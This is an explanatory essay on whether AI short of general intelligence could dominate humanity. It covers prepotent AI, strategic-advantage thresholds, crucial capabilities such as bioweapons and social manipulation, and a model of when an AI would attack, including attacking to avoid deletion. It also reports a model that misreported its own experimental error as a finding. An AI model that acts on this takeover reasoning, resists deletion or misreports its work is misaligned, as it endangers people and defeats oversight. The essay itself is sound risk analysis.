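# Whether AI Without General Intelligence Could Dominate Humanity

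## What would it mean for an AI to dominate humanity without general intelligence?

An AI would dominate humanity if it controlled physical resources, such as land, energy, factories and computers, and humans could neither take back that control nor limit it. Much of the debate about losing control of machines assumes that the danger begins with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most or all cognitive tasks. A smaller body of work examines whether machines could take control of the Earth without AGI. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) argued that increasingly capable AI could conceivably cause human extinction without ever reaching human-level intelligence or fully general reasoning. Their analysis centers on "prepotent AI", roughly AI whose effects on the planet are vast and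 unstoppable.

If only a generally intelligent machine could dominate humanity, governments could treat AGI as the danger and prepare for its arrival. But if a system without general intelligence could do it, they are watching for the wrong thing, and believing that AGI is decades away is no reason to feel safe.

AGI is also a poor warning sign because people cannot agree on whether it has arrived. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there". The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither man had named a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. Specialists in Australia disputed the claim in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*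 (2026). If Huang and Brockman are right, AGI in their sense is not enough for dominance, because humans still hold the Earth's resources. It may not be necessary either, but that question is still open.

### The basic terms

Critch and Krueger use "AI system" to mean any collection of one or more automated decision-making units. The units may cooperate or compete, and rival organisations may have built them. A single chess program counts as an AI system, and so does a group of ten thousand trading programs that belong to different banks and react to one another's orders.

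An AI agent takes actions itself, while a more passive system gives information to a user, who then acts. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Aguirre (2025) treats autonomy as a matter of degree, with an agent being more autonomous the less outside input or oversight it needs.

Nearly all important modern AI runs on neural networks, mathematical structures whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of numbers called model weights. Training gradually adjusts these numbers until the network performs well at its task. The finished weights are stored in a file, and anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model, so nobody can withdraw it once someone has published the file.

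Alignment is the problem of making an AI system behave well by the values of a person, an institution or humanity as a whole, and it is separate from dominance. Aguirre distinguishes an AI that obeys its user from a "sovereign" one, which pursues its own goals but acts broadly for the common good. A sovereign AI could permanently take control of the planet's resources from humans and still treat people kindly, while an obedient one could control them for its owner against everyone else.

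The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "superintelligence" to mean an intellect that far surpasses even the most gifted people at almost everything, from social skills and wisdom to creative work in science. Critch and Krueger accept that superintelligence is probably possible and plausibly dangerous, but they don't start from it because a machine could be a threat without every skill on that list. They also think Bostrom's argument that superintelligence would be unstoppable relies on the machine behaving more or less as a rational agent, which they would rather not assume.

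Existential risk has a narrow and a wide sense. Critch and Krueger use the narrow one, human extinction, because it is fairly concrete and almost everyone agrees it would be bad. Bostrom's wider sense includes any permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. If machines took over the Earth and kept a few million people alive in comfort, with no prospect of regaining control, Bostrom could count that as an existential catastrophe. It would not be one in the narrow sense, even though the machines would dominate humanity completely. The narrow sense is useful because it separates dominance from extinction, so one can ask how likely dominance is to lead to extinction.

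### What counts as general intelligence

The term AGI began in technical papers and its meaning has shifted since, as Musser observed in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. Current definitions differ enough that a system can qualify as AGI under one but not another.

Aguirre thinks "human-level AI" is a poor definition, since people differ enormously at any given task and AI is already far better than them at some tasks and worse at others. He proposes instead that the letters A-G-I stand for autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). Full AGI has all three at or above the level of top human experts, a standard he says no single human meets. A program that is brilliant but narrow, or broad but in need of constant supervision, is not AGI.

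In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as AI that at least matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They divide a standard model of human cognitive abilities into ten equally weighted domains, such as reasoning, memory and vision, and measure them with tests adapted from those psychologists use on people. An AI that scores 100% counts as an AGI. The scale doesn't score autonomy separately, which *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) attributes to the scale's origin in human psychological testing. An AI with modest reasoning and great independence would therefore score poorly, even if it caused a lot of harm.

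If Aguirre is right about the danger, the answer to whether AI without general intelligence could dominate humanity may be close to no. He locates the existential threat in systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence. He calls powerful AI without that combination Tool AI, and he expects society to be able to govern its risks as it governs those of other powerful technologies. But he considers Tool AI safe only as long as its makers engineer it to be controllable in proportion to its capability. That condition narrows his apparent disagreement with Critch and Krueger to systems that fall short of AGI and were not engineered to be controllable.

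### Intelligence and power

The AGI debate tends to conflate intelligence, which is what a system can work out, with power, which is what it can change in the world and then hold. According to Aguirre, the companies and countries racing to build AGI believe that "intelligence equals power" and that they would be its best stewards. He thinks they are wrong about who would end up with the power, because AGI would absorb it rather than hand it to its makers.

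Intelligence can come without power. A top chess program finds moves that no human could predict, but it controls nothing beyond the board. The same can be true of states. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) note that even if a superintelligence designed a complete missile defence, how fast a country could build it might still depend on the industry it already had. They also note that Britain introduced the first tanks in the First World War, but Germany, which adopted tanks more systematically, surpassed it in the Second.

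Power can also come without much intelligence. A virus that kills its host has worked out nothing at all.

Holding power is harder than gaining it, because dominance requires a change that people cannot undo. An intruder who shuts down a power grid causes great disruption but gains no lasting power if engineers restore the supply within a week. Intelligence still matters, because a clever system can gain power by inventing things, earning money or persuading people, and because people hand control to systems they find useful. Those who think AGI is necessary for dominance disagree with those who don't about how much intelligence, and what kind, a system needs to gain power in these ways.

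### Three ways to fall short of general intelligence

"Without general intelligence" can describe quite different machines, and an argument that works for one may be worthless for another.

One kind of AI without general intelligence is the narrow system with a single strong skill. Developers train it for one task or a small family of tasks and must retrain it for anything else. Aguirre thinks developers could probably train a narrow AI to outperform people at nearly any discrete, well-defined task a person can do. Its results may surprise people, but it stays within its scope. Of the systems without general intelligence, this kind is the hardest to imagine dominating humanity, because seizing and keeping the Earth's resources does not look like one well-defined task. Its skill would have to yield resources directly, as a virus's does.

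Another is a system with an uneven capability profile, often called "jagged" by researchers, which is superhuman at some tasks and poor at others. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues gave GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of 2025, full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from experience. Its total score was 57%. They warn that such totals can mislead, because a system that scored 90% overall but zero for memory would have a kind of amnesia. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that plain averages overstate generality because high scores in some domains offset failures in others. The same models score far lower on its stricter measures.

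A gap in an AI's abilities might prevent it from dominating humanity. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues compare a mind to an engine, whose weakest parts ultimately limit it. By that reasoning, an AI with poor memory could not carry out anything as long as a takeover. One reply is that a weakness matters only when a task depends on it, and that developers find ways around weaknesses. For example, they give a model with poor memory a very long text to work from, or a search tool to make up for unreliable recall. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues call these workarounds "contortions" and judge that long texts fail as a substitute for memory once a task needs days or weeks of accumulated context. This is a real objection, but it is based on the models of 2025 and considers each model in isolation.

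The remaining case is many limited systems acting together. Critch and Krueger define "AI system" broadly enough to include it, and they stress that a catastrophe could come from the combined behaviour of many systems interacting with each other and with people, rather than from any single machine. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. By the company's account, an internal model more capable than GPT-6 Astra generated the proposed proof, and the company then used Astra to formalise and verify it. The AGI Society correctly observed that abilities spread over several systems do not all belong to Astra, and so cannot show that Astra is an AGI. But the combined abilities of a group of systems still matter for dominance, because people would face all of them.

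The leading models of late 2026 are far above most people in mathematics and code but do less well at ordinary office work. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of problems meant to challenge elite mathematicians, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model has already helped to solve long-open problems. At programming, however, Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, found Astra behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models real tasks from their own employer, the research group Epoch AI, and the two best met 65% of the standard for staff. In one pilot experiment, Astra set a limit too low, which caused 22% of the runs to return no answer, and then reported the failures as a key finding about the models under test. A month later, Hong (2026), in *How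 good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported that none of six models, including the newest leaders, met the employee standard. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, with gaps that now lie more in taste and judgment than in simple errors, though others disagree that it is that close.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that an AI may be a national security concern and still not qualify as AGI, because it cannot fold clothes or drive a car. They advise governments to drop the AGI threshold and watch for particular abilities, such as sophisticated cyberattack and expert-level virology. This is good evidence that AI could do serious harm without being AGI, but weaker evidence about dominance, since a state can recover from a terrible attack. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues come closer to describing dominance when they define a "Self-Sustaining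 AI" as one that could operate indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its existence. They say that this and the other types of AI on their list can arrive before or after AGI, but they do not argue for that claim. A system could also sustain itself in a small part of the internet without dominating anyone.

### Turing and Wiener

The worry is older than the term AGI. Critch and Krueger quote two early statements of it, and the two rest on different grounds.

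In 1951 the computer scientist Alan Turing assumed for the sake of argument that thinking machines were possible. Once they had started, Turing wrote, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". He reasoned that the machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, so people should expect them to take control at some stage. In this scenario, the machines take control because they come to think better than people do.

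In 1960, the mathematician Norbert Wiener described a much less demanding way for people to lose control of a machine. He imagined a bottle factory run by a program for maximum productivity, which may bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before the owner learns that production should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener's general warning concerned machines that people cannot interfere with once they have started them, because "the action is so fast and irrevocable" that the information needed to intervene arrives after the action is complete. A machine can meet that condition without general intelligence, even if all it can do is make bottles. It only has to act faster than that information arrives, which is why the factory can take months to ruin its owner.

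## What is prepotent AI?

Critch and Krueger call an AI system or technology prepotent if deploying it would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has, in a way that humanity could not stop. "Prepotent" is an existing English word meaning very powerful or predominant. Wiener's bottle factory is not prepotent, because it ruins its owner rather than transforming the planet, and the owner can still close it.

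### The two tests

The definition has two parts, an impact test and a stopping test, and a system must pass both.

A system passes the impact test if its effects are at least as significant as everything humans have done to the Earth so far, including the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Only the effects count, so a system can pass even if it has no goals and its makers did not intend the result.

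A system passes the stopping test if no group of humans alive at the time, even the whole species, could stop or reverse the transformation if everyone in the group suddenly agreed that they should. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020), Critch gave electricity as an example of something hard to stop. He thinks that if every human decided today to give it up, they probably could, though with great difficulty. So electricity fails the stopping test, even though it has changed the world.

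Changing the character of the transformation does not count as stopping it. If machines were covering the continents with factories and people got them to spare the coasts, the system would still be prepotent, even though saving the coasts would be worthwhile.

The definition is also conditional. It concerns what would happen if somebody deployed the system, so a model locked in a laboratory can be prepotent before it has done anything. The definition applies to technologies as well as single systems. Critch compares a system to a strawberry on a piece of toast and a technology to jam spread all over it. Developers might correctly find one system harmless, and then other people might copy and modify it until the copies together are a threat.

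Prepotence overlaps with dominance, but a system could have one without the other. A machine that seized every mine and power station and then ran them exactly as before would dominate humanity, yet it might fail the impact test. A swarm of self-copying machines that stripped the Earth of its metals could be prepotent without controlling anything in the ordinary sense. I expect prepotence and dominance to coincide in most realistic cases, because a system that could hold the world's resources against everyone could also use them to transform the world.

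### Why the definition leaves out superintelligence

Critch and Krueger wanted to find what they call "minimum viable existential risks", the smallest sets of capabilities sufficient to threaten human existence. Such a threat may require fewer skills than superintelligence does. They also wanted to avoid assuming rational agency. Bostrom's case relies on that assumption in its "instrumental convergence thesis", the claim that agents with very different goals would seek many of the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. That thesis hardly applies to a large group of trading programs or a runaway factory.

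Critch gave a more practical reason in the interview. He does not want people to put off dealing with existential risk until superintelligence exists.

The report names three capabilities that might each make an AI prepotent. Technological autonomy, the ability to outdo the combined efforts of the world's top scientists, engineers and industry professionals, could let a system expand its operations in ways people could not counter, or build another system that did. Replication speed could let it copy itself and consume the Earth's resources before civilisation could intervene. Social acumen could let it manipulate nations into ceding control of their resources, suddenly or gradually. Critch called his own illustrations of these capabilities "science fiction scenarios", and he finds runaway replication less plausible than technological autonomy, though he has no strong view on this.

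Their argument for the possibility of prepotent AI is that humans are a product of random evolution and natural selection, so there is no obvious reason why something else couldn't surpass them at controlling their physical surroundings. This shows that prepotence breaks no known law of nature, but it doesn't establish the harder claim that any one of the three capabilities would be sufficient on its own.

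*AI Could Defeat All of Us Combined* makes a related argument that does not depend on superhuman ability. AIs with roughly human capabilities could come to outnumber people and command more resources, and would then have the advantage if they coordinated. Unlike Critch and Krueger's argument, this one may still assume general intelligence, since machines with broadly human abilities might well count as AGI.

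*Andrew Critch and David Krueger publish “AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)”* (2020), the announcement of the report by the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, where Critch worked, describes prepotence as weaker than superintelligence and more likely to occur before it. If every superintelligence is prepotent, prepotent AI must arrive before superintelligence or at the same time. But if people could build a superintelligence and keep it under control, superintelligence could come first.

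### Transformative, prepotent, extinctive, unsurvivable

Prepotent AI is a kind of transformative AI, and it includes narrower categories of its own. The funding organisation Open Philanthropy uses "transformative AI" to mean AI that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution. AI roughly needs to pass only the impact test to count as transformative.

Critch's example of AI that is transformative but not prepotent is a robot that sells solar panels door to door. It sells them so cheaply that every roof ends up with them, fossil fuels become unnecessary, and countries depend less on one another for energy, which changes geopolitics. The robot is not prepotent because people could stop it by agreeing not to answer the door.

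Transformative and prepotent AI are harder to tell apart under the definition in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which treats "practically irreversible change" as the core of what makes any change transformative. By that definition, transformative AI is already unstoppable to some degree. The two categories can still be separated, because "practically irreversible" is a weaker condition than the one Critch and Krueger set. Nobody expects humanity to go back to life before electricity, so that change is irreversible in practice, but humanity could probably reverse it if everyone agreed to.

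Unsurvivable AI is a subset of prepotent AI whose deployment would bring about conditions in which the human species cannot survive. Any unsurvivable system is prepotent, because people who could stop the transformation could save themselves, and making the Earth uninhabitable is clearly a large enough change to qualify. The report mostly calls such systems "misaligned prepotent AI", or MPAI. Critch later said he would rather people spoke of unsurvivability, because treating extinction as the point where misalignment begins implies a value judgment. The name stayed because some readers of a draft preferred "misaligned".

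Because the definition draws the line at extinction, an unstoppable system that kept humanity alive in permanent misery would not be MPAI. The interviewer, Lucas Perry, found it strange that futures worse than extinction would fall on the "aligned" side, and *Summary of AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* likewise remarks that the definition "obviously misses some very bad outcomes". I think "unsurvivable" is a better word than "misaligned" because readers are unlikely to mistake "survivable" for "good".

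Critch and Krueger also describe an intermediate category, "extinctive" AI, in which a prepotent system leads humanity to an extinction that people could have prevented at every point. For example, an unstoppable system might provide for everyone so well that people gradually stop having children. They could resume at any time, and the Earth would remain habitable until the last of them died. Critch and Krueger acknowledge that the distinction may matter a great deal but don't develop it much, partly because they suspect that most prepotent systems would be unsurvivable.

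*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* deliberately leaves open what it means for a system to "bring about" a result. If system A builds system B, and B makes the Earth uninhabitable, it isn't obvious whether A also counts as unsurvivable. Anyone who wants to certify a system as safe would need to settle this, especially if the system can build others.

### When a system becomes prepotent

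A "prepotent AI deployment event" happens when somebody deploys a system that is already prepotent, or when a system already in use becomes prepotent. Critch and Krueger treat the two alike because in both cases humanity loses control from that point on.

The same goes for the wider and narrower categories, and since each category contains the next, the events must come in a fixed order:

*T*(transformative) ≤ *T*(prepotent) ≤ *T*(unsurvivable)

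Here *T* is the time of the event. After the first event, an enormous change is coming, but people may be able to stop or reverse it. After the second, they can't, although they may still be able to influence its direction. After the third, they can no longer prevent extinction. All three events can happen at the same time if somebody releases a system that is unsurvivable from the start.

These times mark the loss of an ability, and the visible harm may come much later. In Critch's example, a technology becomes unsurvivable in 2085 if humans are doomed by that year, even if they take a long time to die out.

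An AI system can become prepotent after deployment by gaining an ability it lacked. Critch and Krueger imagine that group A deploys a powerful system for managing machine-learning development online, which isn't prepotent because it lacks one key cognitive ability. Around the same time, group B publishes an open-source algorithm. The system finds the algorithm, uses it to acquire the missing ability, and becomes prepotent, even though neither group built a prepotent system.

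A technology can also become unsurvivable without changing, because humanity has become more vulnerable. Critch and Krueger give the example of a war between humans, which might destroy the resources or cooperation needed to control a system already in use.

The definition doesn't require any of this to happen quickly. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts the usual picture of an abrupt AI catastrophe with an "accumulative" one, in which smaller disruptions build on one another until they cross critical thresholds. Either could end in a prepotent deployment event, but in the accumulative case it might be impossible to identify the day it happened.

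### Four test cases

A superhuman chess engine fails both tests. It transforms nothing outside chess, and humanity could delete every copy if everyone wanted it gone. Recalling it would still be difficult, because thousands of copies sit on private computers. That difficulty is a real problem for dangerous models, but it falls well short of what the stopping test requires.

A superintelligent adviser that its owners can switch off is harder to classify. It might easily pass the impact test, for instance by designing a century's medicines, weapons and power plants. It still isn't prepotent if people can turn it off and undo or halt what it started. But the stopping test applies to the transformation, so being able to switch off the machine is not always enough. If people had followed its advice and released a self-spreading organism, switching off the adviser would not stop the organism.

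People might also lose access to the switch. *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* asks whether a superintelligence that is not prepotent is "even a meaningful concept". I think it is, because a superintelligence could work out how to escape control without being in a position to do it. An adviser whose only access to the outside world was through a few careful people might never get the chance. That would be much less plausible if millions of people consulted the adviser every day and depended on it, since a superintelligence, by Bostrom's definition, would also have better social skills than any human.

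The definition of prepotence gives its most awkward result for an automated economy that people could halt if they agreed to, but don't. Critch and Krueger describe how automated companies might spread from finance and manufacturing into mining, drilling and forestry, until together they can sustain and expand an economy with no humans in it. Humans would then have nothing to offer in trade and no leverage over the companies. Their report treats this final stage as possible prepotence. For a long period before that stage, the companies still rely on human technicians, courts and power stations, so people could stop them by all staying at home. If nobody does, because each country and each investor would lose by stopping alone, the economy may transform the Earth completely without being prepotent along the way.

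A fast self-copying machine with no grasp of politics can be prepotent if it can spread faster than governments respond. Critch and Krueger compare it to a virus, which only has to solve the "domain-specific problem" of overwhelming or getting around the immune system. The machine would still have to count as AI, but their definition of an AI system requires only automated decision-making units, and a simple rule for finding raw material and avoiding obstacles would presumably qualify. It would also have to be physically robust. A program that copied itself across every computer in the world would not be unstoppable if humanity could agree to cut the power, even if doing so had terrible consequences.

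So the adviser may not be prepotent, even though it is by far the most intelligent of the four, and the mindless copier may be. Prepotence is therefore different from intelligence, and the economy example shows that it is also different from danger.

### Difficulties with the definition

*The Need for Better Terminology* suggests that prepotence may be a more useful concept than superintelligence for thinking about existential risk, because a superintelligence would arguably threaten human existence only if it were prepotent. That seems right to me as far as it goes, but the definition of prepotence has several problems when applied.

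To be prepotent, an AI must match humanity's impact on the planet, which includes turning much of the habitable land over to farming and altering the atmosphere. An AI that took permanent control of one large country might not qualify, nor might one that held the world's electricity supply forever and used it sparingly. *Uncontrollable AI as an Existential Risk* uses a related concept with no impact test, under which an AI is uncontrollable if it can get round "nearly all" human attempts to correct or restrict it. This definition covers the smaller cases, but it treats the AI as an agent that plans towards a goal, an assumption Critch and Krueger were trying to avoid.

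A threshold based on impact also gives little warning. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) objects to using the concept of transformative AI to forecast whether AI will disempower humanity, because a transformation on that scale is "the result, not the cause". Prepotence has the same problem because of the impact test. Knowing that a system would transform the world reveals nothing about what sort of machine it would be, so any forecast has to rely mostly on the three capabilities.

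The unanimity condition leaves out failures of coordination. It is useful because it separates what humans are able to do from what is politically possible, and a system that could defeat a united humanity could also defeat a divided one. But people almost never all agree, so for most purposes they can't stop a system if stopping it would take perfect agreement.

The condition also fits badly with social acumen, one of the three capabilities on the list. In Critch's example, a socially gifted AI gets itself elected to office and brokers deals between nations. Whenever people try to unite against it, it divides them again with whispers, threats or offers, so no alliance lasts long enough to stop it, even though everybody wants it to stop. The stopping test starts by supposing that everyone agrees, which seems to assume away the AI's power to divide people.

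There are two ways to rescue the example. The agreement might come too late, after the machine has gained control of armies and factories that would defeat even a united humanity. Social acumen would then explain only how the machine gained power, not how it keeps it. Or people might agree at first but need to stay agreed while they act, which the machine would prevent. I think this second reading is closer to what Critch describes, but it makes the boundary harder to draw, because ordinary rivalry between nations also breaks up alliances. We would have to call a system prepotent when the system itself causes the disagreement, but not when people disagree on their own, as in the example of the economy that nobody halts.

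The stopping test also doesn't account for the harm that stopping an AI would cause. By Critch's reasoning about electricity, something is stoppable if people could stop it at all. An AI that ran every hospital, farm and water supply would therefore count as stoppable even if switching it off would kill billions. Many people would say they had already lost control of such an AI. Elsewhere in their report, Critch and Krueger do recognize this danger, noting that the ability to shut down a deeply embedded system is open to abuse, and that this is a general argument against building AI whose sudden shutdown would cause widespread harm.

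Because prepotence is relative to humanity, the threshold also changes over time. A system that was prepotent against the defences of one decade might not be against those of the next, and a system that wasn't prepotent could become so if people grow weaker or more dependent. This is inconvenient for regulators, who can't rely on certifying a model once, but it isn't really a flaw, since the danger does depend on both the system and humanity. People can therefore reduce the danger by improving their own ability to stop machines, without changing the machines.

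Finally, nobody can measure prepotence directly, because it concerns what would happen after deployment. The only conclusive experiment would be to deploy the system and fail to stop it. Critch and Krueger accept that avoiding unrecognised prepotence would take a "rigorous scientific theory", which they say researchers still need to develop. As the *Summary* explains, one of their twenty-nine research directions is to identify which capacities a research group would need to build prepotent AI, so that governments could set audit requirements. Auditors could then check for those capacities instead of trying to measure prepotence itself, but they would miss any route to prepotence that the list of capacities didn't cover.

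### Would a benign prepotent AI be welcome?

A prepotent AI need not be hostile. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Critch describes one that forever builds infrastructure all over the world and looks after everyone's health and education, so that humanity never goes extinct. He says he knows many people who think that building a machine to control the Earth and protect humans is the best thing anyone could do for humanity. They reason that people may well destroy themselves if left alone, and that something better should take charge.

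One can add to their case that an AI is easy to turn into a weapon if it obeys whoever controls its off switch. People may also use such an AI rashly because they expect to be able to undo the results. They would be more careful with a machine they knew they could never recall.

Critch grants that the argument for a protector makes sense but still concludes that "we should never make prepotent AI." His main reason is that if the builders made a mistake, they would have no second attempt. Humans can live only within a narrow range of physical conditions, so most large changes to the Earth would kill them. In his words, "If we aim and miss, we definitely, definitely die." He contrasts this with climate change, which people could still stop if they all agreed. He also values the protection of having many separate off switches. If half of humanity were destroyed, the other half would probably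 notice and respond, whereas a single system in charge of everything is a single point of failure.

The disagreement is partly about two probabilities. Let *m* be the chance that an attempt to build a benign protector fails and causes extinction, and *d* the chance that humans without a protector eventually go extinct in a way it would have prevented. If survival were all that mattered, building the protector would make sense only if *m* were smaller than *d*. Nobody knows either number. But people can keep working to lower *d* while they remain in control, and they can no longer reduce *m* after deployment. That favours waiting, unless *d* is so high that there is little time to wait. Critch thinks that almost any prepotent AI people could conceivably make would be unsurvivable, which implies that *m* is close to one. But he admits that he may be the one who is confused and that making it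 safe might turn out to be easy.

Critch thinks people might decide, on reflection, that any system they could not stop is fundamentally wrong because human autonomy is valuable. In that case, no prepotent AI would be truly benign, even if it kept people alive and looked after them well.

He also has a political objection. He would not worry about one of ten laboratories succeeding if they were working on ways for AI to live safely alongside society, but if all ten were working on a safe takeover of the world, he would be nervous that one might wrongly believe it had found a way. I think this should persuade even someone who thinks *m* is fairly low, because the laboratory most likely to go ahead is the one with the lowest estimate of *m*, and the lowest of ten estimates is probably too low.

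However, a rule against ever building prepotent AI would be hard to keep. Every country and company would have to follow it for as long as anyone could build such an AI. A machine powerful enough to enforce the rule forever, even against the wishes of all humanity, would itself pass the stopping test. An ordinary treaty would not pass the test, but it would work only while people chose to keep it.

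## What other danger thresholds have been proposed in place of general intelligence?

Prepotence is one of several proposed danger thresholds that do not depend on general intelligence. Others are based on an AI's effects on the world, its strength relative to everyone who might resist it, or properties of the AI itself. The choice of threshold matters in practice because people can test for an ability in a laboratory but can observe an outcome only after it happens.

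### The size of the change

Transformative AI is the loosest of these ideas. Besides the rough notion of a transition on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution, Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gave a more detailed definition. It covers any AI that fits at least one of three descriptions:

- It could do everything human scientists do in developing some new technology, and that technology goes on to drive such a transition.
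- It could do, unaided and at about the cost of human labour, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of its wages.
- It is itself the main driver of the transition, as a surveillance system or an autonomous weapon might be.

Of Karnofsky's descriptions of transformative AI, only the one about jobs requires a wide range of abilities. He deliberately included AI that surpasses people in a few fields but lacks many other human abilities. One of his examples is a system that reads the scientific literature, proposes hypotheses and designs experiments, and so speeds up science as much as the Scientific Revolution did. He thought such a system might bring different risks and benefits from a superintelligence. Including narrower systems also gave him more possible routes to transformative AI, which supported his estimate of at least a 10% chance that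 it would arrive within twenty years.

Transformative AI is a crude measure of danger, since an AI that cured most diseases might qualify. Karnofsky did not propose it as one, and he left discussion of the risks for later. *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI* (2019) objects that some people stretch the term to cover changes on the scale of electricity or the internal combustion engine, while others mean something far more drastic. Open Philanthropy later published a note to clarify that it meant an extremely large change.

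### Winning, or merely doing terrible damage

Bostrom's threshold is a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and other assets big enough for an agent to achieve "complete world domination". The agent could be a machine, a government or a company.

Whether an AI has a decisive strategic advantage depends on its opposition, so examining the AI alone cannot settle the question. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be sufficient today. The entry adds that domination may be much harder than destruction, because it may require a position that no existing or future attack could overturn.

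Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage comes closest to dominance of the thresholds discussed here, but it leaves out some of the worst disasters. The AI researcher Kaj Sotala gives the example of an AI that attacks civilisation, destroys most or all of humanity and is itself destroyed in the process. That AI would never have dominated anything, so it would not have had a decisive advantage. Sotala therefore proposed a lower threshold, the major strategic advantage, in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (2018). An AI has one if its lead is enough to pose a catastrophic risk, which he defines as serious damage to human well-being worldwide and at least ten million deaths.

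The lower threshold is useful for planning defences. Sotala (2024), in *Rozłączne scenariusze katastrofalnego ryzyka SI* (the Polish translation of the full chapter), notes that some defences might stop an AI from dominating the world but not from killing millions. A catastrophe might also make a worse one more likely, because damaged institutions would be less able to coordinate and plan when the next AI project went wrong.

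However, a major advantage is much weaker evidence of dominance. The Second World War killed far more than ten million people, and humans still controlled the Earth afterwards.

### Only the abilities that matter

Sotala also made the most direct argument that a takeover would not require superintelligence. The usual case for worrying is that an AI could become superintelligent and that a superintelligence could take over the world. Sotala argues that people worry about a superintelligence because they assume it has whatever mental abilities a takeover requires, so an AI with only those abilities would be just as dangerous.

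He calls such abilities "crucial capabilities". The full chapter concentrates on three:

- biological warfare, meaning the ability to develop and release diseases
- cyberwarfare, meaning the ability to attack the computers that run essential services
- social manipulation, meaning the ability to get enough people, or one sufficiently powerful person, to do what the AI wants

Sotala says that other such abilities no doubt exist, and that many different combinations might be as dangerous as superintelligence, so blocking one combination would not make people safe. An AI might also use one ability to acquire another. For example, an AI skilled at manipulation could recruit a biologist, and an AI skilled at hacking could blackmail one with stolen secrets.

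In the full chapter, an AI becomes a catastrophic risk when its offensive ability in some key area can defeat existing defences. The level of skill that makes an ability crucial therefore depends on those defences, and it need not be superhuman. Sotala points out that the Soviet Union could produce roughly 90 to 100 tons of modified smallpox virus a year, and that American and Russian nuclear weapons could probably kill most of humanity. He thinks nobody has caused such a disaster because of the values of the people in charge, not a lack of ability.

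Sotala argues that an AI does not have to be superior to people in every dimension to be dangerous, "just the ones we care about." He is answering some critics who dismiss worries about superintelligence because intelligence is not a single quantity. A mind can be brilliant in one respect and feeble in another, they argue, so it makes little sense to call a machine simply "more intelligent" than people. Sotala can accept this. If anything, it helps his case, because if abilities are separate, an AI could have the dangerous ones without the rest.

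The argument's logic is sound, but it doesn't establish how few abilities an AI would need. If taking over the world requires strategy, engineering, persuasion, learning from mistakes and a dozen other skills, an AI with all of them would be close to generally intelligent. Sotala admits that he has no complete list. His examples mostly concern mass killing, which takes fewer skills than ruling. He also notes that an AI might need to rebuild essential infrastructure after an attack, which requires a good deal of engineering. So the argument strongly supports the claim that a limited AI could gain a major advantage, but offers weaker support for the claim that the advantage could be decisive.

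He writes mostly about AI advanced enough to count as general, but he says that crucial capabilities in narrow fields could appear at any point between narrow AI and superintelligence. Companies have since adopted a similar idea, which the Carnegie Endowment (2024) calls "tripwire capabilities", in their safety policies.

### Why a weak AI might act early

Sotala thinks that competition between AIs could lead an AI to attempt a takeover well before it was almost sure to win. If so, even weak AIs could be dangerous.

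Suppose that two AIs could each gain a decisive advantage given enough time. The longer either one waits, the more likely it is that the other moves first. Each therefore has reason to act at the moment that gives it the best overall chance, even if that chance is slim. Sotala borrows a simple model from Shulman to describe the choice. Let *P* be the AI's own estimate of its chance of success, and let *S*, *F* and *C* be the values it places on succeeding, failing and continuing to cooperate. A rational AI attacks if:

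*P* × *S* + (1 − *P*) × *F* > *C*

If success is worth more to it than failure, this is the same as:

*P* > (*C* − *F*) / (*S* − *F*)

For example, suppose a successful attack is worth 100 to the AI and a failed one 0. If cooperation is worth 60, the AI attacks only if it thinks its chance of success is above 60%. Now suppose a rival is about to take over and destroy everything the AI values, so cooperation is worth only 5. The AI then attacks if it thinks its chance is above 5%. It is no more capable than before, but cooperating has become a worse option. The fear that humans are about to delete it would have the same effect.

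An AI might also act early for a smaller aim than world domination, such as getting free of its makers or protecting itself from stronger AIs. In a scenario that Sotala calls "the wars of the desperate AIs", many weak systems act even though they expect to fail, and some cause catastrophic damage before people contain them.

Dependence on humans makes an early attack less likely. An AI that needs people to keep the power on would harm itself by starting a pandemic that killed those workers. Sotala therefore lists a high level of automation among the factors that make an attack more likely. This reasoning assumes an AI that can weigh its options, so rivalry gives no reason to expect an early attack from a system that doesn't plan.

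### Capability, planning and awareness

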